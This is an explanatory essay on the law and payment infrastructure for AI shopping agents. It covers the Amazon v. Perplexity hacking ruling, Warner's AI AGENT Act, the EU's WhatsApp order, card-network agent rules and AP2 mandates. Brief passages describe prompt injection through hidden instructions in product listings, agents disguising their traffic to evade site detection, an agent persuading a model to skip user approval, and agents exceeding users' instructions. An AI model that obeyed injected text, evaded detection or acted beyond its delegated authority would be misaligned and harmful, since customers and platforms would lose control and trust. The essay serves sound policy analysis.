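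An agent that acts while the user is away raises a further difficulty. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, which happens while someone is shopping. But a customer might tell an agent in January to buy coffee whenever the price is good. If the agent chose the seller, the day and the amount in June, it would be harder to say that the customer was the one entering Amazon's site. A court would still have one good reason to reach the same result, because the concern about making criminals of ordinary users would apply just as much. The ruling probably does not cover such an agent, though its reasoning about lenity might.

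Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that courts should ask for whom the agent is acting, not where its software runs. An agent carrying out its user's task would have the user's right to access the site. The provider would lose that protection if it used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting prices for another product. Wu bases this on agency law, the rules on people who act for others, which limits delegated authority to its purpose.

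The test is sensible, but a site would find it hard to apply because it never sees the customer's instruction, which defines the errand. The airline in the Lisbon booking, for example, never learned of the £700 limit. Wu replies that the site can examine the requests it receives and get the rest of the information from the provider during a lawsuit. Unlike Amazon, a small shop cannot afford such a lawsuit. A court in the western states would also have to reconcile the test with *Power Ventures*, which the August ruling left in force.

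Companies can also design around the location test. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) already tells developers that they face less risk under the CFAA if the user's device stays the point of contact with other sites. An agent built this way sends its requests from the customer's browser and home connection, so sites can't easily tell it apart from the customer. The ruling may therefore encourage the designs that sites find hardest to detect.

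### What a site can still do

In a footnote, Smith wrote that the decision leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service with users. Amazon also has several other measures available.

| Measure | Whom it affects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or restrict agents in the terms and close accounts that break them | Customers | The site has to know who used an agent, and it loses their business |
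| Sue for breach of contract | Customers; a provider only if it is bound by the terms | A provider may never have agreed to them |
| Block the agent technically | Agents the site can recognise | A disguised agent may get through, and some human customers may not |
| Bring other claims, such as trespass to chattels (interference with property, here the servers), unfair competition or copyright infringement | Providers | Each claim has its own requirements, such as proof of harm or copying |
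| Bring a hacking claim | Providers whose own servers contact the site | No appeal court has ruled on this for AI agents |
| Offer agents a separate channel on agreed terms | Providers that accept the terms | Others can stay on the ordinary site |

A contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim has failed. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data from LinkedIn was not access without authorisation under the CFAA. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement through scraping and fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the parties then agreed to a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

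The same route is less direct for Amazon. hiQ itself had broken the user agreement, whereas it is Amazon's customers who have most clearly agreed to its conditions. Those conditions allow Amazon to close the accounts of customers who send agents in breach of them, but Wu finds nothing in the record to suggest that it has closed the account of anyone who used the Assistant. The reason is probably commercial, since these customers were there to buy things. If Amazon is reluctant to close their accounts, the threat of closure will not deter many of them.

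Heavy use of contractual terms would also burden everyone else. Goldman warns that people could incur serious liability for failing to check whether each site permitted their software. Few customers read such terms. Agents can read them in seconds, but *ScrapeBench* found that agents often break the terms they have read.

Technical blocking avoids the question of who agreed to what, but the dispute over Comet's user-agent string raises another, which is whether getting around such a block is unlawful in itself. The panel did not decide this. Wu thinks it is not hacking, because Amazon blocked the customer's choice of software while the customer's password remained valid. He regards the block as a contract term enforced by code. *Van Buren* left open whether limits of this kind count as barriers under the Act. Ropes & Gray advises developers not to read the August decision as permission to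 circumvent such limits.

Some shops negotiate instead. Shopify's Agentic Storefronts let agents find products and check out through Shopify's own systems. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have published a standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, that lets shops sell through agents while remaining the seller of record. A shop that offers such a channel can set its conditions in advance.

### The strongest arguments on each side

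Amazon's best argument is that a customer cannot consent on behalf of the site. The customer may accept the risk of a wrong order or a leaked password, but Amazon may also have to deal with the consequences. Amazon compares agents with food delivery apps, which should work openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Site owners also need some legal power to exclude visitors, because they cannot always tell a harmful program from a harmless one. On the panel's reading, a company can ignore a direct refusal, leave its agent unidentified and still not have "accessed" anything, as long as the traffic passes through the customer's computer.

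Perplexity can answer that the customer has a right to enter the account and should be free to choose the tool, as people do with browsers and password managers. Orin Kerr, a computer crime scholar whom Wu quotes, holds that giving someone an account also gives rights to that person's agents. If a site's objection were enough to make a tool unlawful, any site could turn the use of a competitor's software into a federal crime. Such a rule might also hurt Amazon, because its "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' sites, and those retailers could object too.

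Amazon's size strengthens this argument. *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* (Yona, 2026) reports that Amazon has more than 300 million customers and annual revenue above $700 billion. Shoppers can go elsewhere, so Amazon is not a chokepoint, but a shopping agent that cannot use it is much less useful. Amazon's refusal therefore has more effect on which agents survive than a small retailer's would.

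Perplexity has the better argument on the CFAA. Criminal liability should not depend on whether a company has objected to the software someone uses, because that person may not know about the objection. Amazon's narrower demand, that agents identify themselves, is much harder to argue against, since a site cannot set sensible conditions for visitors it cannot recognise. But Perplexity has little reason to identify its agent without assurance that Amazon will let it in. A statutory right of delegation, as in the AI AGENT Act, is one way to provide that assurance.

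### Since the ruling

On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling had weakened site owners' control over "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, which left the panel's decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

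Ten days later Amazon began to block another agent, Meta's new assistant Muse. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent broke the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. As before, Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without being able to see them. This time Amazon enforced its terms with a technical block, which needed no court order.

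On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which Constantin describes as relying on contract law. In it, Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. A factual dispute like this could also affect the hacking claims, because Smith's opinion depends on both companies' description of a system in which Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. He expressly left open what would follow from a different record.

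## The AI AGENT Act: a right of access for registered agents

Amazon's lawsuit concerns what a website's operator may do about an unwanted agent. A bill in the US Senate would limit operators' power to refuse agents by requiring the largest platforms to admit those whose providers have registered with the government. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act.

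Warner had published a discussion draft three weeks earlier, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of the bill as introduced describes the same main parts as the draft, though individual clauses may have changed. Warner has pursued the underlying idea since 2019 through the ACCESS Act, which would let people appoint a trusted third party to manage their privacy and account settings on social media.

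### Which platforms must open

The draft applies to "large online platforms", which are consumer services in communications, retail and information, including social media, online shops, personal finance and AI, that had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. Amazon would almost certainly qualify. So would a popular enough chatbot, whose owner would then have to give rivals' agents access. The draft does not define "customer", which leaves some doubt about whether people who use a service for free count. In the Lisbon booking, the Act might well cover the email provider, but an airline or hotel with few American customers could still refuse the agent access.

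Anyone who uses a covered platform would have the right to appoint a "custodial user agent", meaning software they have expressly authorised to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The agent could buy things, post, and change account settings on the same terms as the user, but could not get more access than the user has. The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* compares the interface to a service door, and gives the example of a shopper sending an agent of their choice to Amazon instead of relying on Alexa.

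### One agent, from registration to removal

Suppose a start-up offers an agent that reorders household goods. The start-up must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, before the agent uses any covered interface. The FTC may accept self-attestation, in which the start-up declares that it meets the terms. The FTC, or a private certification body that it recognises, then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not specify whether the agent may work in the meantime. If it may, it could use people's accounts for six months before anyone has examined it, but a small company that has to wait could run out of money.

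The start-up can also seek certification for its agent. A certified agent is presumed to meet the Act's duties unless someone proves otherwise. Certification bodies must publish their standards and reassess agents periodically. No single agent provider or platform may own a certification body or supply most of its revenue, but this rule would allow several large platforms to fund one together.

A customer then appoints the agent. The FTC would write the rules for verifying and cancelling that appointment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days to identify open protocols that make this possible, or to write model standards where none exist. These would cover credentials for limited and revocable delegation, checks on an agent's identity and registration, immediate notice of cancellations, and auditable records. However, platforms would have to publish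 the documentation for their interfaces within 120 days, two months before NIST's deadline.

The platform sets most of the terms of access. It can limit the number and type of requests, charge for use above the limit, and set security and privacy standards. Its fees and limits must be reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and the start-up can ask the FTC to review them.

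While acting for a customer, the agent has duties that no contract or consent can waive. It must protect the customer's data, follow instructions and reasonable expectations, take ordinary care, and keep records of its actions. It may not benefit itself at the customer's expense or use the data for advertising. A summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) calls this "fiduciary-like" conduct, a reference to the duties of trustees and others who manage people's affairs.

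Under one clause, an agent may not transfer the customer's authority to an AI system that another company operates, unless the customer specifically agrees and that system takes on the same duties. This could cause start-ups particular trouble, because many agents run on a model rented from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The FTC would have to decide whether sending a task to that model counts as a transfer.

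The agent can lose its access in four ways.

| Who ends access | Ground | Reach | The provider's options |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Withdraws consent | That user's accounts | None |
| A platform | The provider has not registered, or the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity | That platform | Register, or complain to the FTC |
| A platform | The agent fails the platform's security or privacy standards | That platform | Fix the fault within a provisional 14 days, or appeal to the FTC |
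| The FTC | The provider or its agent has breached the duties in the Act | All covered platforms | Whatever the FTC's future procedures allow |

### Deregistration as a control

At present, a site that bans an agent affects only its own visitors. Under the draft, registration would oblige Amazon to admit an agent, but it would also be a condition of using every covered interface, so the FTC could end an agent's right of access to all of the largest platforms with one decision. Cloudflare, a private company, has some similar influence through its list of signed agents, but the FTC would have to follow published procedures.

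CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* points out that the FTC could remove a provider from the register but could not bar platforms from dealing with it. Under the draft, a platform "may" refuse an unregistered agent, so a platform that profits from the agent could try to keep it under a private arrangement.

The grounds for deregistration are also narrower than they first appear, because the Act's duties mainly protect the agent's own user rather than people the user might harm with it. An agent that posts fake reviews on its user's instructions may not breach any of these duties, unless the FTC reads the duty of ordinary care broadly. A platform could exclude that agent for repeated fraud, but the draft does not list fraud against others among the FTC's reasons to deregister. The provider could therefore lose access to Amazon but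 keep its right of access to every other covered platform.

Deregistration is a blunt penalty too, because it applies to the provider rather than to a single agent. The FTC might hesitate to deregister a company that millions of people rely on. The draft also treats a person who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider, so every hobbyist would have to register. Evaluating each of them within 180 days could overwhelm the agency.

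### Three principles for access

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) make a philosophical case for something like Warner's bill in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. They propose three principles: delegation, transparency and proportional restriction.

Under the delegation principle, someone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent. Pattison and colleagues argue that the agent exercises the user's existing right and needs no right of its own, much as a relative who makes medical decisions for an incapacitated patient exercises the patient's authority. An obvious objection is that services can forbid customers to share accounts with other people. They reply that a friend who borrows a login gets something they would otherwise have paid for, whereas an AI agent was never a potential customer. This answer is good for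 a newspaper subscription but weaker for a shop, which loses the chance to advertise to the customer while the agent's provider earns money from the visit. The bill adopts the principle only for registered agents on large platforms.

Platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and the people who authorised them. The draft does well on transparency because platforms would have to publish their fees and security standards, and report their reasons for denying access under those standards. The FTC would publish these reports after removing personal and sensitive business information. The paper makes an exception for content that people can read anonymously, where an agent should be able to show that it is authorised without naming its user. Whether the bill would allow this depends on the FTC's rules. CyberScoop reports that providers would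 have to link each agent to its human operator's identity, which could reduce users' privacy.

Proportional restriction is the most demanding principle. A platform should restrict agents only in response to a risk supported by evidence, such as past incidents or safety tests. The restriction must be the mildest measure that achieves its stated aim, and its harms must not exceed its benefits. The draft comes close to this principle by allowing security standards that are "reasonably necessary to address a threat". On appeal, however, the FTC could restore access only if the platform's refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform had submitted. A platform with a defensible reason could therefore keep a ban that was stricter than necessary.

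The draft bill is more permissive towards agents than the paper in one respect. Pattison and colleagues accept that some spaces, such as support groups, may need to keep agents out. The bill has no exception for these spaces, even though it gives agents a right to manage their users' posts and interactions on the largest social networks.

The paper and the draft largely agree about money. According to the paper, platforms say that an agent answering one query can generate 20 times the traffic of a human visitor, and the draft would let them charge for that burden. Pattison and colleagues doubt that lost advertising justifies blocking agents, because people may lawfully use ad blockers. The draft ties fees to the cost, complexity and risk of access, which seems to leave no room for compensation for lost advertising. Platforms that depend on advertising therefore have a strong commercial reason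 to oppose the bill, whatever they think about security.

### Safety as a reason and as a pretext

The competition argument for the bill is that a platform with its own agent has an incentive to exclude rivals and can usually find a safety reason to do it. Amazon, for example, cited account security against Perplexity while developing its own shopping agents. A platform may have both motives, and outsiders can rarely tell which was decisive. Pattison and colleagues count server load, fraud and other people's privacy among the legitimate grounds for restricting agents, but not protecting a platform's market position.

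A European regulator examined such reasons in a dispute over WhatsApp. Until January 2026, people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke on WhatsApp, as they could message a travel agent, according to Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*. The assistants used an interface that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, provides for businesses. In October 2025 Meta introduced a policy banning general-purpose assistants from this interface, which left only its own Meta AI on WhatsApp. In March 2026, while the European Commission was investigating, Meta readmitted the others for a fee.

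The Commission provisionally found that Meta was abusing a dominant position and that the fee amounted to another ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029 (Kelvin Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Associated Press, 2026). Meta objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product for which many European businesses pay. This objection is fair for OpenAI but less fair for Luzia or Poke.

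Meta also argued that technical pressures justified the exclusion. The Commission rejected this argument in its full decision, published on 20 October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta's lawyers at Slaughter and May report that Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August. The Commission's findings remain provisional until it completes the investigation.

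Even this unusually quick intervention came almost eight months after Meta announced the ban. The Commission had issued such a temporary order only once before under the current rules, and to issue this one it first had to find that Meta appeared to dominate its market. Warner's bill would replace that finding with a count of customers. American antitrust law offers excluded rivals less help. Pattison and colleagues read the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision as affirming that companies have no general duty to aid competitors.

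WhatsApp was also an easier case than Amazon. The assistants there only exchanged messages with users and did not log in to their accounts, so Meta had a weaker security argument. Under Warner's bill, a platform with a stronger argument could still use security as a pretext to keep an agent out while the provider fixed an alleged fault. The draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal, so a start-up might win after several months and find that its customers had moved to the platform's own agent.

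### Whether forced access makes platforms less secure

The security argument against the bill is that every new way into a system gives attackers another point to attack. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the effect of mandatory access on platforms' "attack surface" among the bill's unresolved questions. An interface that lets outside software buy goods and change settings for millions of people would be an attractive target. Someone who stole a provider's credentials might be able to use them on several platforms.

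A genuine agent can cause harm too. Language models sometimes mistake text they find on a page for their user's instructions, a weakness attackers exploit through "prompt injection". An attacker might hide instructions in a product listing that cause the household agent to buy the wrong item or reveal the customer's address. The agent's registration would still be valid, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

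But agents already enter platforms through the ordinary website, often in disguise, and a separate interface would make them easier to recognise and control. The effect on security therefore depends on how many agents move to the new interface and how many people start using agents because of it. Nobody has good evidence on either number. The risks are a reason for strict entry standards and fast suspension, both of which the draft permits, but they do not justify excluding every outside agent. When Warner introduced the bill, he cited the July intrusion by OpenAI's test agents into the AI platform Hugging Face, although a register of consumer agents would not have covered those agents.

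### What the bill leaves open

The draft bill does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a room that costs far more than expected. The loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the booking platform or the agent's provider. The bill also does not address when an agent can legally bind its user to a contract. It only sets up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes, and the group's remit mentions harm to businesses and the government but not to consumers. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, plans a separate bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Because that bill would address attacks, it might not cover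 mistakes like the hotel booking.

A second gap concerns agents that operate the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does. The bill was written on the assumption that agents will use the separate interface. An agent that hides in ordinary traffic may not be a "custodial user agent", because the definition requires it to act transparently, and it would then owe its user none of the Act's duties. The Ninth Circuit's ruling also reduces its provider's risk under federal hacking law. A provider could therefore weigh registering against evading detection, and a deregistered provider could return through the browser.

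Platforms below the threshold would have no duty to admit agents, and deregistration would not directly affect them. A small shop could choose to consult the federal register and adopt NIST's protocols. If few did so, agents would work more reliably at Amazon than at its smaller competitors. That might draw more shoppers to Amazon, contrary to the bill's aim of increasing competition.

The required records raise a technical and a legal problem. A provider can easily log what its agent does, because each action passes through software that the provider controls. It is much harder to prove to an outsider that the log is complete and that a particular user authorised each action. Signed requests identify only the operator. Pattison and colleagues think developers could extend existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which already lets people give one service limited access to their account on another.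 The law professor Ellen Goodman is more cautious, writing in Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* that the bill's prerequisites, including privacy and security protections, are not yet in place.

These views are compatible, since the components exist but no agreed standard joins them. NIST's 180 days look short for that work. The IETF's working group took almost 11 months just to adopt a draft specification for signing requests.

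The draft gives only the user access to the records, and the user can tell the agent to delete them. Someone who used an agent for fraud could have the evidence erased before a platform or the FTC asked for it. A minimum retention period would fix this, but honest users would lose some privacy.

### The bill's prospects

S. 5051 has not advanced since its introduction. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as its only sponsor and shows that the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed by then. A senator would then have to reintroduce it, and the committee process would start over.

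Republican support is uncertain. A Republican objection blocked a Warner bill on AI safety around the start of October, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). Pattison and colleagues think laws against platform power could appeal to both parties, but Congress has not passed the ACCESS Act in the seven years since Warner first proposed it. Even if the next Congress acted faster on agents, the new right could take effect as late as a year after the draft became law.

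## Card networks: how an agent's purchase is approved, refused and disputed

Warner's bill has no legal force unless Congress passes it, but card networks can set conditions for agents by changing their own rules, as Visa did in April 2026. In the Lisbon booking, the card issuer could stop a payment above £700 but had no information about the flight. Visa, Mastercard and Google have since built systems that make such limits easier to enforce and are meant to record what the user asked for.

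### The parties to a card payment

A card payment usually involves five parties. The cardholder buys something from a merchant. The issuer is the bank that provided the card, and the acquirer is the bank or payment company that handles the merchant's card sales. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the issuer and the acquirer. At checkout, the merchant sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, which forwards the request through the network to the issuer. The issuer approves or declines it within seconds. This step is called authorisation, and the money moves later.

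Visa's rules apply to everyone in a payment through a chain of contracts, not by law. They govern the participation of issuers and acquirers, which Visa calls its "financial institution clients". Acquirers bind merchants to the rules by contract, and cardholders accept their issuer's terms. A party that breaks the rules risks losing a service it needs. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, networks can fine participants, and a merchant with too many disputed sales may lose its payment processor.

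The company that provides an agent has none of these five roles. An agent that types its user's ordinary card number into a checkout page never deals with the network. Visa and Mastercard have therefore created a new role that agent providers can take on by registering.

### From registration to approval

Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, 2026). Goodwin's lawyers say a provider must register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Visa gives each agent its own signature key after vetting it, VentureBeat reports. In June, Visa also announced a directory of agents and merchants it has verified, according to Fintech News Singapore.

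The user then adds a card to the agent. The agent receives an agent token, a substitute card number issued for its use, with limits the card issuer can enforce or cancel. Phone wallets already use similar tokens. Cancelling the token stops the agent's purchases but leaves the card working.

The agent signs its requests to the merchant's site, much as it would under Web Bot Auth. The merchant checks the signature to confirm that Visa has approved the agent, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes two further parts of the protocol, one linking the agent to a customer the merchant may already know and the other containing a cryptographic fingerprint of the payment details.

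Mastercard's system, Agent Pay, follows a similar sequence but requires less work from the merchant. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025), by Mastercard's chief digital officer, describes the design. Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before it can pay. A company such as Cloudflare can check the agent's signature for the merchant. The agent then enters a token in the ordinary card fields, so the merchant need not write any new code. Merchants that build a closer connection can also receive "purchase intent data", including the contents of the basket, the spending limit and how long the user's permission lasts.

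FBT Gibbons found that Visa's public rulebook now requires identity checks and the use of a token for agent transactions, while Mastercard's public rules on processing transactions did not mention agents. Mastercard relies instead on the conditions of Agent Pay and on older rules about stored cards. In a dispute over an agent's Mastercard purchase, a lawyer would have to argue from rules that were not written for agents.

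The issuer still has to approve the payment, and its fraud checks are designed for human buyers. Many issuers use 3-D Secure, a protocol for checking online shoppers, which can use up to 150 pieces of data about the device and the person using it. An agent running in a data centre may show no typing rhythm or screen activity, which looks suspicious. The issuer may then ask the user for a fingerprint or a code sent by text message. If the user is asleep, the purchase will probably fail. UK and EU rules on strong customer authentication often require such a check anyway.

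Older card rules also divide payments into those the cardholder starts and those a merchant starts under an earlier approval, such as a monthly subscription. FBT Gibbons notes that an agent's purchase fits neither category well. The cardholder may have left days before the purchase and may never have approved any payment to a shop the agent chose. Payment firms can link a later purchase to an approval the user gave at the start, but they designed this method for other purposes, and some issuers apply their checks more strictly than others.

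### Running shoes for up to $120

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes in size 9 for up to $120, and the agent's token carries that limit. The agent finds a pair for $135 and tries to buy it. The payment request shows the token, the merchant and the amount. The request is refused because the amount exceeds the limit.

The agent next orders a $115 pair that the shop has only in size 7. This time the request shows a registered agent, an ordinary shoe shop and an amount below the limit, so the issuer approves it. The request doesn't include the shoe size. Lowering the limit would not help, since the right shoes and the wrong ones can cost the same. A limit can also block a purchase the user would have welcomed, such as a $115 pair in size 9 that comes to $125 with shipping.

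A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The panel, held in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed how banks could verify what a customer had delegated. It also discussed the risk that a shopping task could give software access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires.

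An agent token limits that exposure much better than a shared password does, which may partly explain why banks support tokens while shutting agents out of their own websites. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that four of the largest US banks turn away agents that log in with a customer's details. The banks let outside agents see account information but not move money on their own. Major banks also detect and remove unauthorised agents already working inside accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026). Unlike Amazon, a bank can offer agents a second channel where it sets the limits itself.

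### How mandates record the user's request

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to supply the missing information. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in. According to Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, Mastercard contributed a related system, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google.

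AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user authorised an agent to buy or pay. The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the company that supplies the payment credential, to the merchant's payment processor and, where relevant, to the card network. Either kind can be "open", meaning that it sets conditions for a future purchase, or "closed", meaning that it approves one particular purchase. (Descriptions of the first version call the equivalent records intent and cart mandates.)

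A user who is present can approve the closed mandates directly. If the user wants the agent to shop alone, the agent first drafts open mandates from the user's request. A separate screen then shows them to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The specification forbids using a language model to run this screen, because the agent could persuade the model to skip the user's approval. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, which prevents another agent from using them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.

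When the agent finds suitable shoes, the merchant signs a description of the order and its price. The agent then signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, each containing a cryptographic fingerprint of that order. The credential supplier checks the payment mandate against the user's limits before releasing a payment token. The merchant checks that the goods meet the user's conditions, and its payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to that order. Deterministic code must perform all these checks, even if the company running it uses AI elsewhere. Afterwards, the merchant and the payment processor issue signed receipts.

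AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the conditions a user can set. A payment mandate can specify a maximum price, permitted sellers, dates, and a total budget for repeated purchases. A checkout mandate can list the acceptable products by their codes, which can be specific enough to identify a gold trainer in women's size 9, as in the documentation's example. If the user signed a list containing only size 9 shoes, the merchant would have to refuse the order for size 7.

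| Attempted purchase | Token with a $120 limit | Token and AP2 mandates |
|---|---|---|
| $135 pair, size 9 | Refused | Refused |
| $115 pair, size 9, with $10 shipping | Refused | Refused |
| $115 pair, size 7; mandate lists only size 9 codes | Approved | Merchant refuses |
| $115 pair, size 7; mandate lists the size 7 code by mistake | Approved | Approved |

The last row shows the weak point, which is the agent's translation of a request such as "running shoes" into product codes. The agent must repeat the purchase back to the user, but if it has chosen the wrong code and the user approves the screen without reading it closely, the mistake will pass every later check. A merchant that finds the request too vague can insist that the user return and confirm. Each confirmation catches some errors but reduces the convenience that people use an agent for.

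Another weakness is that AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign open mandates with its own key instead of the user's, if the other parties trust that provider. In a dispute between the user and the provider, the main evidence of the user's wishes would be a record that the provider signed. A signature made with the user's own key would be much better evidence.

The protocol's mandates and receipts can be combined to show what each party saw, but the specification does not cover how long anyone must keep them, how a bank would obtain them, or how a dispute would be decided. An issuer handling a complaint about the shoes would normally hold only the payment mandate. It would need to get the checkout mandate from the merchant or the shopping agent, either of which might have a reason to withhold it.

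AP2 separates the two records partly for privacy, since a card issuer does not need to know what its customers buy. Sending the issuer every shopping list would make disputes easier to settle but would also give it a detailed picture of its customers' lives. The protocol's approach seems right, provided the issuer can obtain the list once a customer disputes a purchase.

### Who pays for the wrong shoes

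The user would probably start by sending the shoes back. If the shop does not accept returns, the user can complain to the card issuer, which may begin a chargeback. In a chargeback, the issuer takes back the payment through the network, and the acquirer normally recovers it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the chargeback with evidence about the sale.

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which implements it, give US credit card users two possible grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. The first is that the user did not authorise the payment. This will be difficult to argue, because a payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin's lawyers think this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. The second is that the goods were not accepted or not delivered as agreed. This may also fail, because the shop sent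 exactly what the agent ordered, but a disappointed customer has good reason to try it.

If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss, even though it could not have known the customer's size. Large merchants can use contracts to pass this risk to the agent's provider, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power. A signed checkout mandate would help a small shop show that it delivered what the customer approved. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, warn that courts and regulators have not tested such records.

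The chargeback process does not involve the agent's provider, whose software made the mistake. The user could sue the provider for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority, but few people would sue over a pair of shoes. At the Clearing House conference, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. A good argument for this is that the provider is the only company that sees both the request and the purchase, and that it can redesign the agent.

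That rule is harder to apply when the user's instructions did not mention the problem. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight meeting every condition the user set, but with only one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. The user may reasonably say that any sensible person would have rejected the flight, while the provider may reasonably reply that nobody can list every condition in advance and that some customers will blame the agent for choices they merely regret. Goodwin expects courts to decide such cases on their facts, including what records exist. If providers had to pay for every disappointing purchase, they would probably ask for confirmation so often that delegation would lose much of its value.

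### Regulation E and the borrowed card

Different law covers payments from a bank account, including those made by debit card. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E protect American consumers against unauthorised transfers, but give them no general right to dispute a purchase over a problem with the goods, such as the wrong size. The card networks voluntarily add protections, such as a promise that cardholders pay nothing for unauthorised purchases, but that promise also depends on what counts as unauthorised.

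Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority". The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access. If a consumer lends a debit card to a brother to buy groceries and he buys a television, the bank does not have to refund the money. The consumer is responsible for the brother's purchases until the consumer tells the bank that he may no longer use the card.

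On one reading, an AI agent is in the brother's position. Goodwin's lawyers regard this as largely settled and say that a user who hands over credentials is responsible for what follows, whether the recipient is human or AI. FBT Gibbons thinks current law probably makes the user responsible too, but considers this a gap in consumer protection. Its example is an agent that is told to buy a replacement filter and buys the wrong one at double the price. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens now tell customers they are liable for what agents do with their accounts. Citi was among the first banks whose cardholders could use Mastercard Agent Pay.

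The other reading rests on the words "actual authority". On this reading, the user authorised only size 9 shoes for up to $120, so the agent had no authority to buy outside those terms and the bank should refund the purchase. Klungness and colleagues consider it unresolved whether giving an agent access to an account meets the regulation's test for authorisation, and what happens under the regulation when an agent violates its instructions.

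Some commentators also question whether the exception applies, because it refers to a "person" and software may not be one. Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* calls this a significant grey area. The argument helps consumers less than it seems to. Regulation E treats companies as persons, so a bank could say that the user gave access to the agent's provider. The regulation also defines an unauthorised transfer as one started by a person, so a consumer who argues that no person was involved might lose the protection altogether.

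Agent tokens make the comparison with the brother less convincing in some cases. The rule about borrowed cards is fair to banks because a bank cannot know what the customer told the brother. But an issuer that accepted a $120 limit knows about that limit. If a $135 payment went through because the limit failed, the bank could hardly claim ignorance, and the second reading would be fairer. The size 7 shoes are more like the television case, because the bank never learned what size the user wanted.

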